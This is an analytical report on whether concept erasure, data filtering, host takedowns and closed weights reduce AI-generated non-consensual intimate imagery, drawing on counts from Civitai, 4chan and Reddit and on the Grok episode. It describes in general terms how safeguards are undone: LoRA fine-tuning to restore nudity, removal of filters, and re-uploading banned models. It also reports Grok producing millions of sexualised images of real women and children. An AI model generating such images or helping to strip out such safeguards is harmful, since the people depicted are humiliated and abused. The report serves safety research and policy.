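A company might worry that publishing the results would advertise how easily people can undo its work. It could reduce that risk by reporting the budget and the outcome but withholding the training pictures and settings. The commercial risk is harder to address, because a developer that admits its safeguard can be undone in half an hour looks worse than a rival that never ran the test. Developers therefore have little reason to publish unless customers or regulators expect the same test from all of them.

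## What counts from model-sharing sites show

Model-sharing sites record what large numbers of people have done with image models outside research experiments on erasure and filtering. Civitai, the most popular of these sites for sexual content, lists the fine-tuned versions and LoRAs that users have built on each base model. If removing nudity from a model hinders people who want to generate it, users should build fewer sexual add-ons for that model than for its rivals. They built far fewer for Stable Diffusion 2, but mostly because they built very little of any kind on it.

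### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

Kamachee and colleagues counted the models on Civitai derived from Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on filtered data, in November 2022 and the larger SDXL in July 2023. The last column of the table is the number of sexual models divided by the ratio.

| Base model | Sexual models | Sexual models per other model | Other models (approximate) |
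|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | 930 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 | 27,600 |

Version 1 has 199 times as many sexual models as version 2, which Kamachee and colleagues present as a success for filtering. But that gap is the product of two smaller ones:

$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx \frac{75{,}700}{930} \times \frac{0.49}{0.20} \approx 81.4 \times 2.45 \approx 199$$

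People built about 81 times as many non-sexual models on version 1 as on version 2, and the ratio of sexual to non-sexual models was about two and a half times as high for version 1. If version 2 had been as popular as version 1 but kept its own ratio, Civitai would list about 15,000 sexual models for it, which is 59% fewer than for version 1. The actual number is 99.5% fewer.

Filtering may also have caused the 81-fold gap. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who wrote that people abandoned Stable Diffusion 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content". (NSFW, "not safe for work", usually means sexual material.) The user was exaggerating, since Gandikota and colleagues still generated some nudity with the model, but a reputation for not producing it could still have driven people away. Those people may also have been the keenest builders of add-ons in general, so the model could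 have ended up with far fewer add-ons of other kinds after they left.

Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may not have been the only cause. Another Reddit user complained that version 2.0 was "pretty poor for celebrities, artists, and NSFW content". A filter for adult images shouldn't make a model worse at imitating painters, but Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder with one that recognised fewer artists' and celebrities' names. People who mainly wanted pictures in a particular illustrator's style had a good reason to stay with version 1 regardless of the filtering.

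Version 2 also came out at a bad time, only three months after version 1 and in the same month that Civitai launched. People had already written tools and tutorials for version 1. LoRAs made for one version generally don't work with the other, so each new add-on for version 1 gave people another reason to keep using it. SDXL later overcame the same disadvantage, but it was a much better model and brought back the original text encoder alongside a new one. Its success therefore doesn't show whether the filter or the text encoder did more to hurt version 2's adoption.

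The smaller gap, in the ratio, is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it may be biased in both directions. People who wanted nudity could stay with version 1, so those who chose version 2 were probably less interested in sexual content, which would make filtering look more effective than it was. Filtering could also look less effective than it was, because a model that is bad at drawing nudity needs more add-ons than one that is good at it. The ratio also differs by a factor of 1.4 between SDXL and version 1, so a factor of 2.5 is fairly large but not extraordinary.

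Kamachee and colleagues also searched Civitai's pictures for three words associated with nudity. They found at least 179,345 results for version 1 and 128 for version 2, a roughly 1,400-fold gap. Splitting that gap in the same way would also require a count of ordinary pictures.

They conclude that filtering can make a model much less useful for sexual content "without eliminating broader capabilities". The counts support the claim about sexual content better than the claim about broader capabilities. If the filter did cause the 81-fold gap, Stability AI reduced sexual use of version 2 largely by losing its other users as well. Those users could also go back to version 1, which was free and already on their computers. Nobody knows how many people gave up making sexual pictures because of version 2, and the number could be close to zero.

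### A filtered model that people did use

Alibaba reported scoring all the training data for sexual content and filtering it when building its video generator, Wan. It gave no details and didn't reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for some. Wan still became the leading open model for sexual videos.

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models in three ways. They searched for each model's name in three ordinary and three sexual Reddit communities, counted models on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models, and counted videos on Civitai. The table gives the shares for five of the ten families, with ordinary material first and sexual material second.

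| Model | Reddit search results | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | 90.6% / 94.1% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | No figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | 3.3% / 4.9% |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | 6.1% / 1.0% |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% / 0.2% | 13.6% / 0.7% | No figure |

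On Reddit, Wan's share of sexual material was two and a half times its share of ordinary material. Among videos on Civitai, it accounted for nearly all material of both kinds, so its lead there reflects general popularity. Kamachee and colleagues also list HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video as disproportionately sexual, but this is doubtful because each has a larger share of ordinary material than of sexual material on two of the three measures. Some of the searches were also crude, such as the one for "Mochi", which is the name of a rice cake as well as a model.

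Wan and Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that whether people adopt a filtered model depends a lot on what else is available. Stable Diffusion 2 competed with an unfiltered model that was about as good, and people stayed with the unfiltered one. Wan offered something that older open models did badly, so people adopted it and added the sexual content themselves. Alibaba's filtering of Wan may also have been weak, which would make the comparison less informative. But if a model is clearly the best one to download, missing nudity probably won't keep people away for long.

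### How one person's work reaches thousands

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) has the best count of add-ons for depicting real people. It covers every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024, a total of 34,439 models with 14.9 million downloads. Four-fifths were LoRAs. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women, one depicted a man and two depicted groups. Some of the subjects were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

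These add-ons are easy to make. Many of the descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues read mentioned as few as 20 pictures of the person, though some of the most popular models used about 200. One video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a high-end gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Most users never have to fine-tune a model themselves. Each model had 433 downloads on average, so if one took 15 minutes to train, that is about two seconds of training per download. Downloads varied widely between models, and the 100 most popular accounted for almost a tenth of the total.

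Only 2,804 people had uploaded the models. Half of them had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975. On average, there were more than 5,000 downloads per uploader. Erasure would make little difference to downloaders as long as a few thousand people kept uploading.

A celebrity LoRA teaches the model a face but doesn't restore nudity, so the base model has to supply the body. If a developer has erased nudity from the base model, someone who wants NCII also needs an add-on that restores it. Users can apply several LoRAs together, so someone already downloading a celebrity LoRA has to find one more file.

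In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for models advertised for a purpose that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. They found 23,947, about three-quarters of them for sexual content. Two companies that generate images on their own servers offered 3,930 of these models, so their customers can use them without downloading anything, owning a graphics card or knowing how a LoRA works. One group linked to 668 of the models also made models to order and displayed 914 completed commissions.

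### From models to pictures

Model counts measure harm only indirectly. One file can produce any number of pictures, or none if the person who downloads it never uses it. People who want to hurt somebody they know may keep the model to themselves. "Sexual model" is also a loose category. Hawkins and colleagues, judging only by titles, classed 3.3% of the Stable Diffusion models they examined on Civitai as sexual, whereas Kamachee and colleagues' ratio for version 1 implies about a third. The samples differed, but uploaders also have reasons to keep titles discreet. Of the 34,439 celebrity models, only 77 had the tag "nude", while 4,998 had the tag "sexy".

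Many sexual models have little to do with photographs of people. Wang and colleagues classed about a third of the sexual models they found as realistic, and only 935 of all 23,947 models as depicting real people. The most common base model was Illustrious, an offshoot of SDXL that specialises in drawn characters. A safeguard that discouraged people who make cartoons could therefore greatly reduce the number of sexual add-ons while hardly affecting NCII.

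For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts, from January to March 2026, from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of someone. They identified 24,105 AI-generated images and videos and used a commercial detector to guess which model had produced each one. They left out photographs in which someone had only replaced the clothing, because the detector handles those badly.

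Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, accounted for 42.4% of the remaining images and Flux models for 15.3%. Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. The detector may often be wrong about individual pictures, but the overall pattern agrees with the counts from Civitai and Reddit. It also supports Kamachee and colleagues' assumption that people favour the same models for NCII as for sexual content in general.

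These results are discouraging for a company that hopes to reduce abuse by erasing nudity from its next image model. In early 2026, the largest share of the images came from a model family whose most popular versions were released in 2022 and 2023. People who make NCII don't seem to need the newest image generator. For video, where older tools were much worse, they had moved to a model released in 2025. A safeguard in a new open model should therefore matter more when the model can do something that older ones can't.

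Counts of celebrity LoRAs mostly miss the victims in the 4chan posts who aren't celebrities. Cui and colleagues estimate that these people appeared in 55.8% of the images and videos. Their classifier was right in only 88% of test cases, so the true figure could be somewhat different. Some newer tools need only one photograph, so the abuse of these victims could continue even if the count of face LoRAs fell to zero.

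These counts leave out casual users who tried a model, failed to get a nude picture and gave up, because they leave no add-on or forum post behind. A site with 10,000 sexual add-ons for an erased model might have had 20,000 without the erasure, or the same 10,000. To find out, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in whether the developer erased the concept, and developers don't release such pairs.

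### What happens when hosts remove models

If a few thousand uploaders supply everyone else, the sites that host their files are an obvious place to intervene. At the time of Hawkins and colleagues' research, Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the example pictures were decent. Hugging Face had a stricter rule against content published without the consent of the people it depicted, but the researchers still found almost 200 models of real people there.

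Civitai tightened its general content rules on 23 April 2025. Wang and colleagues found that the next day, people added many Civitai models to an archive site that publishes no content rules. In their sample, the number of new models uploaded to Civitai itself hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

In May, after pressure from payment companies and new regulations, Civitai banned models designed to depict real people. Kamachee and colleagues cite the news site 404 Media, which called the ban a "major blow" to the people making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). But users then organised to save more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Some of the models stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

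Some of the activity may have moved to forums. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that mentions of tools and other resources on 4chan rose sharply two months after Civitai removed the models. Three-quarters of the requests for resources there came from people who wanted tools to make images themselves. The timing is consistent with users moving from Civitai to 4chan, but other events that summer could also explain the rise.

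People who know where to look can still easily find removed models. Cui and colleagues found that 63.0% of the sexual models that users of the 4chan board shared through one archive had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. Wang and colleagues found a much lower share, 12%, for everything in their sample that was listed on an archive. A possible explanation is that the 4chan board's users particularly wanted models of real women, which Civitai had banned.

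Removal may still have reduced the number of models available, even though copies survive. The 5,000 models that people re-uploaded to Hugging Face equal about a seventh of the number that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. By the end of May 2026, Wang and colleagues found only 935 models of real people on eight sites, including Civitai and an archive. Much of the difference between the two teams' counts comes from their methods, because Wang and colleagues searched by keyword for models that advertised a prohibited purpose, while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything with a particular tag. Even so, the drop is large enough that the ban probably explains some of it.

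A casual user is also less likely to come across a model in an archive than on the front page of a popular site. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of the Hugging Face repositories that stored an archive's files had no description or an empty one, which helps hide them from moderators but also from anyone who searches Hugging Face directly. People who have heard of the archive can find the models through its own search page.

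Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to only 424 Hugging Face accounts, so the archive may be more vulnerable than it looks. They recommend that hosts share digital fingerprints of the files they remove, so that a ban on one site triggers a check on the others. This would have made the transfer of 5,000 models to Hugging Face much harder, but it wouldn't stop someone from altering a file slightly or storing it on a site that doesn't cooperate.

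Civitai's ban on models of real people does little to protect erasure. According to Wang and colleagues, the site's rules don't restrict models for realistic sexual content as such, so a LoRA that restores nudity to an erased model can stay up if it doesn't depict a real person. Hosts could ban add-ons that undo a developer's safeguards, but this would also remove a lot of lawful material that their users want.

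Erasure and moderation can still complement each other. If a host removes the LoRA of a person's face and the developer has erased nudity from the base model, someone who wants NCII has to replace both. Each step is small, but a teenager who can't find either file may give up sooner than one who lacks only the face LoRA. We can't tell from the counts how often this happens.

### FLUX.2 so far

FLUX.2 is the closest thing to a real-world test of suppression in the weights. Wang and colleagues counted the add-ons advertised for prohibited or restricted purposes by the end of May 2026.

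| Base model | First released | Add-ons for prohibited or restricted purposes | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | August 2024 | 1,844 | 84 |
| Qwen-Image | August 2025 | 148 | 15 |
| FLUX.2 | November 2025 | 116 | 19 |
| Z-Image | November 2025 | 830 | 138 |

These counts seem to support suppression. Z-Image, an open model from Alibaba, came out within days of FLUX.2 and attracted seven times as many of these add-ons. FLUX.1 averaged more than four times as many per month as FLUX.2.

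Model size could explain much of the difference, though. Z-Image has about 6 billion weights and runs on an ordinary gaming card, while FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion. The smaller [klein] versions of FLUX.2 came out later, so people had less time to build on them. Qwen-Image, another large model, attracted slightly fewer add-ons per month than FLUX.2. Perhaps large models attract few add-ons of any kind because few hobbyists can train them at home.

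Repeating the Stable Diffusion 2 calculation would help separate these explanations, but it needs the number of ordinary add-ons for each model, which Wang and colleagues don't give. The suppression would look weak if people had made 200 ordinary add-ons for FLUX.2 alongside the 116, but strong if they had made 5,000. The 116 also include add-ons for copyrighted characters and other purposes besides sex, and Wang and colleagues count different versions and copies on different sites separately.

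Even a complete count of add-ons could mislead, because one good LoRA may be enough for everyone. A more useful record would show how long after release the first add-on that reliably restored nudity appeared, how well it worked and how many people downloaded it. If it appeared within a weekend, the suppression delayed restoration only briefly, however few add-ons followed. If nobody had managed it after six months, Black Forest Labs would have good evidence for its prediction that its safeguards are harder to get around than other developers'. Civitai and Hugging Face already have the upload dates and download figures, so they could compile most of this record without training or testing any models.

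## Studies of who is stopped by a small obstacle

Counts from model-sharing sites leave out people who tried an erased model, failed and gave up. No study found so far measures how many people an erased checkpoint deters, so the evidence is indirect. Surveys and interviews with people who have made abusive images suggest that many casual users never handle a checkpoint themselves. Experiments on pornography sites and search engines suggest that very small obstacles can still stop a sizeable minority of people.

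### What people who make abusive images use

Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) describes an online survey of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, run in September and October 2024. Of these, 2% (24 people) said they had used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else. Of those 24, 70% had downloaded the app from their device's app store, and 30% hadn't needed to download anything. Most had discovered the tools through social media (71%) or search engines (53%). The tools they named included AI apps and ordinary photo editors such as Photoshop, but none of Thorn's examples is the kind of image-generation checkpoint from which a developer would erase concepts.

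With only 24 people, the true share who use app stores could be between about half and 85%, even if the sample were random. The 2% is probably too low, because Thorn recruited minors through their parents and some may not have wanted to admit it. In its 2023 survey of 1,040 children aged 9 to 17, Thorn found that 11% knew of peers who had used AI to make nudes of other children. That is compatible with the 2%, since a whole class may know about one pupil.

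For *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed fifteen victims and ten Australian adults who had made and shared sexualized deepfakes. One of the ten found a website through Google and uploaded the picture. Another used an app, and a third relied on a friend's subscriptions to several services. The ten often remarked on how easy it was. They came from a recruitment company's database and agreed to talk about what they had done, so they may not be typical.

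Kamachee and colleagues think a substantial fraction of the people who make NCII are teenagers, but neither study can confirm this, because Thorn surveyed nobody over 20 and the youngest maker Flynn and colleagues interviewed was 22.

Motive may matter as much as skill. Some of the people Flynn and colleagues interviewed were curious about the technology or wanted to amuse their friends, and they might well have given up if their first attempt had failed. Others wanted revenge. One had put altered pictures of a former partner on fake profiles on three dating apps, and someone prepared to do that probably wouldn't stop because a model needed a ten-minute fix. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms, reports that control and power are more fundamental motives than sexual gratification, and that many people also wanted to humiliate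 the person publicly. But ISD studied online requests and discussions, and people who ask strangers for such pictures may be more hostile than those who experiment privately.

There is less evidence about people who make CSAM. Kamachee and colleagues cite the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material. In January 2026, the IWF reported that it had found 26,362% more photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 than in 2024, or about 265 times as many. A few prolific offenders could account for much of the increase, and the figure doesn't show which tools the videos' makers used or whether a small obstacle would have stopped any of them.

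### The obstacle falls on whoever builds the app

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 websites that offer to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. In July 2024 they went through each site as a new customer would, noting its advertised features and prices. For ethical reasons they uploaded no pictures, so they did not test how well the tools work. Nineteen of the sites specialised in undressing women. The cheapest paid plans averaged 31 cents per image and ranged from 6 cents to a dollar, excluding one site that used human experts. Customers need a photograph and a way to pay, but do not have to handle a model checkpoint themselves.

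Many of the sites say they build on open-source models. If a developer has erased nudity from such a model, the site's builder has to restore it, but only once. Suppose this took a programmer a week and cost $4,000. That would add 40 cents to the cost of each image, more than the average price, if the site sold 10,000 images, but less than half a cent if it sold a million. An article from USENIX, a computing association, mentions one site that claims more than 100,000 users a day. If that is true, and one user in eight bought a single image at the average price, the site would recover the $4,000 in a day.

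Five of the 20 sites sold API access, which lets another company's software use their model, for an average of $92. A buyer can open a new nudification site without training a model or knowing which checkpoint the site uses.

Customers can also hire someone to do the technical work. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identifies 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a freelancing site. Some freelancers offered to train a sexually explicit LoRA or model to order. Over half of the sellers aimed their services at OnlyFans, where performers sell their own material, so some of the work may be consensual. But 82.8% of them advertised features that make deepfakes possible.

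This is a serious problem for the argument that erasure deters casual users. If most of them use apps, erasing concepts from a checkpoint affects them only if it stops app builders, who can usually retrain the model or start from an older one. Immunization might hinder builders more, but only if the older models were noticeably worse. If the 24 young people in Thorn's survey are typical, removing nudification apps from app stores would affect casual users more directly than anything a model developer can do to the weights.

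### Who still starts from a checkpoint

Some beginners do run models themselves. *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) analysed only the text of 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about making NCII and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities for AI-made sexual content. The material dates from June to November 2025.

Reddit and 4chan serve different people. On Reddit, promoters direct newcomers to commercial apps, often in return for free credits. On 4chan, experienced users dislike the apps and teach newcomers to run models on their own computers. The 4chan comments mentioned LoRAs 13,834 times and models 10,009 times, but commercial nudification products only 284 times. The nudification checkpoint mentioned most often on 4chan came up 1,049 times there and 18 times on Reddit.

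Newcomers on 4chan get help, which reduces the effect of any obstacle in the weights. Medeiros and colleagues found 172 users who posted generated images under a name, 71 of whom had taken part in other ways first. Of those 71, 40 had already interacted with someone who taught others. They see this as a sign that teaching leads onlookers to make images. But they don't say how many people who never made images had also interacted with a teacher, so the teaching may have made little difference. Named users also wrote only about 4% of the comments. Still, a teacher would presumably recommend a checkpoint that already works, so a newly erased model would slow a newcomer down only until someone shared a restored version.

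Erasure is more likely to stop people who have no such help. Someone might install a model to make ordinary pictures and only later think of trying it on a photograph of an acquaintance. This is easier with models such as FLUX.2, which can copy a person's appearance from a photograph without fine-tuning. Others may use a general-purpose image website whose owner runs the checkpoint as released. Both groups could do real harm, but none of these studies estimates how many people are in either.

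Many people on 4chan seem unable or unwilling to make the images themselves. Medeiros and colleagues counted 17,702 requests for someone else to make one. Using an automatic method, they found replies fulfilling only 62 of them, though they probably missed some because a person can post a picture without replying directly to the request. People asked strangers thousands of times for images that a website would have sold them for about 31 cents each. Some of these people may be easy to deter, but others may also have been using the apps or wanted pictures that the apps don't make.

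### Warning messages

The experiment closest to NCII used a fake website called Swap My Babe. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022) randomly assigned 528 people trying to enter the site to three groups. One group went straight to the landing page. Another first saw a text warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear to be under 18 is illegal. The third saw the same warning with an animation.

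| What visitors saw | Share who tried to enter |
|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| Text warning | 43% |
| Text warning with animation | 38% |

The text warning cut the share who tried to enter by 17 percentage points, so it stopped about 28% of those who would otherwise have tried. If the groups were equal in size, the true drop is probably between 7 and 27 points. The extra 5 points from the animation could easily be due to chance. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to research on crime prevention, rates such warnings as effective based on more than one study.

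This result gives some support to the view that small obstacles matter, because the warning did not technically prevent anyone from continuing. But the warning told people that they might be about to break the law, while an erased model usually just draws the wrong thing, and the user may conclude that the model is bad and look for a better one. The visitors had also put in very little effort, and someone who has spent an evening installing an image generator may be more reluctant to give up. Finally, the experiment measured one decision on one site, so some of those who turned back may have gone elsewhere soon afterward.

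Related trials can also show who turns back from a fake site, but not what those people do afterward. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users Attempting to Access "Barely Legal" Pornography* (2022), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues divided 419 people among five conditions at another fake site. It claimed to offer "barely legal" pornography, which the researchers used as a lawful substitute for CSAM.

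The trials also suggest that safeguards can be useful even if they don't block anything. A developer could have the standard software for an open model show a legal warning when someone requests a sexual picture of a real person. Anyone could delete the warning, just as users deleted the original Stable Diffusion filter, but some people might stop when they saw it. The warning could also work well with erasure, because it would explain why the picture hadn't appeared.

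### The chatbot on Pornhub

A larger test took place on Pornhub's British site, whose owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms. According to the IWF's *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), anyone who searched for one saw a warning and a chatbot that offered help from Stop It Now, a service for people worried about their sexual behaviour towards children. The evaluation covered March 2022 to August 2023, during which the chatbot appeared 2.8 million times.

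Searches for CSAM fell, and in most sessions with a warning, the user didn't appear to search for it again. In WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*, Scanlan calls the fall significant and says the messages work. Far fewer people sought help. Users requested information about Stop It Now 1,656 times, about once for every 1,700 times the chatbot appeared, and clicked through to its website 490 times.

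The evaluation is weaker evidence than the randomised trial, despite its size. Everyone who used a banned term was supposed to see the warning, so there was no comparison group to show how far searches would have fallen anyway. The site had also been showing a warning for a year before the chatbot arrived, which makes the chatbot's effect hard to identify. The data also count sessions rather than people, and according to Scanlan's slides, *reThink Chatbot*, most of these sessions contained only one CSAM search. Someone who searched once, saw the warning and moved to another site would look the same in Pornhub's records as someone who stopped for good.

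In one way, Pornhub is closer to an erased model than the fake websites are, because people asked a real service for something its owner, Aylo, didn't want to provide. But Aylo can update its list of terms and change the site at any time, while a developer can't change a checkpoint on somebody else's computer. Pornhub's users also couldn't retrain the search engine to give them what they wanted.

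Prichard and Scanlan both worked on the randomised trial and the Pornhub evaluation. A test by an unrelated team would strengthen the case for warnings, especially if it studied people trying to generate images rather than people looking for existing ones.

### Search results and piracy

Kamachee and colleagues base their argument that small obstacles matter mainly on online piracy. They cite the review by Smith, which found that legal sales rose by 11 to 14% when search engines removed pirate links. They also cite work by Danaher (2017), which concluded that people move towards legal services even when search engines only rank pirate sites lower. A determined viewer can still find those links by scrolling further.

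The increase in sales doesn't show what share of pirates changed their behaviour. Suppose people buy 100 films and pirate 50. If sales rise by 11 to 14 films, and all the new buyers would otherwise have pirated, 22 to 28% of the piracy has turned into purchases. If people had pirated 200 films, the same rise would represent only 5.5 to 7% of the piracy. Sales also leave out anyone who stopped pirating without buying, so the total effect on piracy could be larger.

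Viewers who can't easily pirate a film can buy it, and someone who wants a picture of an invented naked adult can settle for lawful pornography. Someone who wants a nude picture of a particular classmate has no lawful substitute. They can give up or find another abusive tool, and the piracy studies don't show which they would choose.

The nearest equivalent for NCII would be for search engines to remove nudification sites from their results, as ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* recommends. This could affect the people in Thorn's survey who found their tools by searching.

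### Where deterred users go

Even if small obstacles make people give up on one tool, critics of erasure can argue that those people just switch to another. Evidence from nudification services partly supports them. ISD found that 31 websites hosting such tools received a total of almost 21 million visits in May 2025, and that new versions quickly appeared when someone removed a tool. Gibson and colleagues identified 24 nudification sites, and four had disappeared by the time they finished collecting data, which left 20 available to people who had used those four.

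These observations show that the supply recovers, but not that every user moves to the new source. If a site with 1,000 users closes and a new one opens, 900 of them may move to it, or only 300. Total visits don't show how many moved, because newcomers may replace people who gave up.

The rise in mentions of tools on 4chan after Civitai's ban is weak evidence that people moved there. Medeiros and colleagues' data begin on 9 June 2025, after the ban, so they include no ordinary month before it to compare with that summer.

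A clearer example comes from Reddit, where one nudification app dominated the promotional posts until October 2025. Its owner then changed the terms of service so it could end its rewards programmes and take back users' credits. Mentions of the app fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Some users moved to other apps. This suggests that a modest change by one company can disrupt promotion even when competitors exist. But the change removed a reward for promoting the app and didn't make images harder to create, so the number of people using the app may not have fallen.

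A direct study would be fairly simple to run with lawful pictures of invented adults. Researchers could give adult volunteers either an erased model or the original, ask them to make explicit pictures, and record whether they gave up, restored the content, downloaded somebody else's LoRA or switched to another tool. Payment shouldn't depend on the result, because volunteers paid to succeed would probably be more persistent than ordinary users. The study could estimate the share of people whom erasure deters and the share of those who then find a substitute. The estimate of people stopped depends most on these two numbers.

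Even a study like that would miss people who turn to abuse that needs no image generator. Of the ten makers Flynn and colleagues interviewed, seven had also misused real intimate images. If a model could not generate nude images of a former partner, someone who had real ones could share those instead.

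## What keeping the weights closed has and has not prevented

A company that keeps its model's weights closed can still control how people use the model after release. OpenAI restricted DALL·E 2 carefully in 2022, and there is no sign that people used it to make non-consensual intimate images on a large scale. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, restricted its chatbot Grok so loosely that users made well over a million sexualised pictures in nine days.

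### What a provider can do after release

A hosted service runs every request on the company's own computers, so the company can check the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the model runs, and check the picture before the user sees it. It can also log who asked for what, suspend people who repeatedly request banned images, and search the logs for tricks that got past the filters. When it fixes a weakness, the fix applies to every user. Businesses that host an open model such as FLUX.2 can do all this too, but not for people who run the model on their own computers.

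Closed weights also prevent most relearning, because users cannot train the model themselves. The main exception is when a provider sells fine-tuning. The provider can inspect the customer's pictures and keep the resulting model on its own servers, but even harmless pictures can weaken suppression, so it would have to test the model after every job. An employee or a hacker could also leak the weights, which would leave the company no better off than if it had published them.

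For NCII, preventing fine-tuning matters less than it used to. Some newer hosted models can edit an uploaded photograph without fine-tuning, so protection depends almost entirely on what the provider chooses to block.

### DALL·E 2

Before releasing DALL·E 2, OpenAI filtered sexual images out of the training data and had outsiders attack the model. Users had to register with a verified email address and say how they intended to use it. OpenAI blocked explicit prompts and celebrities' names, checked the finished pictures, suspended suspicious accounts and kept updating the system. Researchers later got some sexual content past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no successful large-scale use of DALL·E 2 to make non-consensual intimate images of particular people.

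This is a good record, but keeping the weights closed may not deserve all the credit. Only OpenAI had the logs, so outsiders could have missed some abuse. Stable Diffusion also came out only four months later with a filter that anyone could switch off, which gave people who wanted NCII little reason to keep struggling with DALL·E 2. Nobody knows how DALL·E 2's safeguards would have held up if it had remained the best tool available.

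### Grok

xAI took a different approach to sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues note that it deliberately allowed its video generator, Grok Imagine, to make such content, which was unusual for a leading closed model. They also cite a 2025 article in 404 Media reporting that Grok would undress women in public on X, the social network that xAI owns.

In late December 2025, X users began sending Grok's account many requests to alter photographs of women and children, and the account posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (New York Times, 2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used AI models to sort 525,000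 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

They also report an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, of over three million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children. The group based this on a sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 pictures, so sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

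The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January. Fortune (2026) reported an earlier 24-hour count in which Oh found about 6,700 an hour on Grok, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes.

These numbers aren't quite comparable with counts of deepfake pornography, because many of Grok's pictures weren't nudes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok typically refused to generate nudity but would show people in revealing clothes. The pictures still humiliated real people. This is a warning for developers who rely on erasure, because a model with nudity thoroughly erased could still have made many of them.

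### What xAI changed

On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image tools on its site to paying users, which significantly reduced the number of images. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X argued that the restriction would make it easier to hold abusers accountable. But people could still generate images for free in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

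The following week, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothes, even for paying users. It also blocked users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that the account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

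So xAI could sharply reduce the flow of public images within days, and it could have acted much sooner. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. X had also published three annual reports on the risks of its service, as EU law requires, but none assessed Grok.

The problem continued after the changes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the people shown hadn't consented. The article doesn't give the date of that test, so the result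 is weak evidence about how Grok behaves now.

DALL·E 2 and Grok were both closed, so closure alone can't explain why their records differ so much. Grok was a newer model built into a huge social network, and its public posts made abuse much easier to count. But xAI also chose to let strangers edit photographs of real people and to post the results automatically. Closed weights give a company control over its model, but how much misuse this prevents depends on how the company uses that control.

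### What regulators did

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. California's attorney general was among the investigators, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Landers, Cuevas and Craig report that some countries banned Grok.

Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's timeline, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, so the case concerns X. The law firm Katten explains that British law treats AI-generated pictures shared on a social network like any other user's post. The law doesn't cover a chatbot if it talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography.

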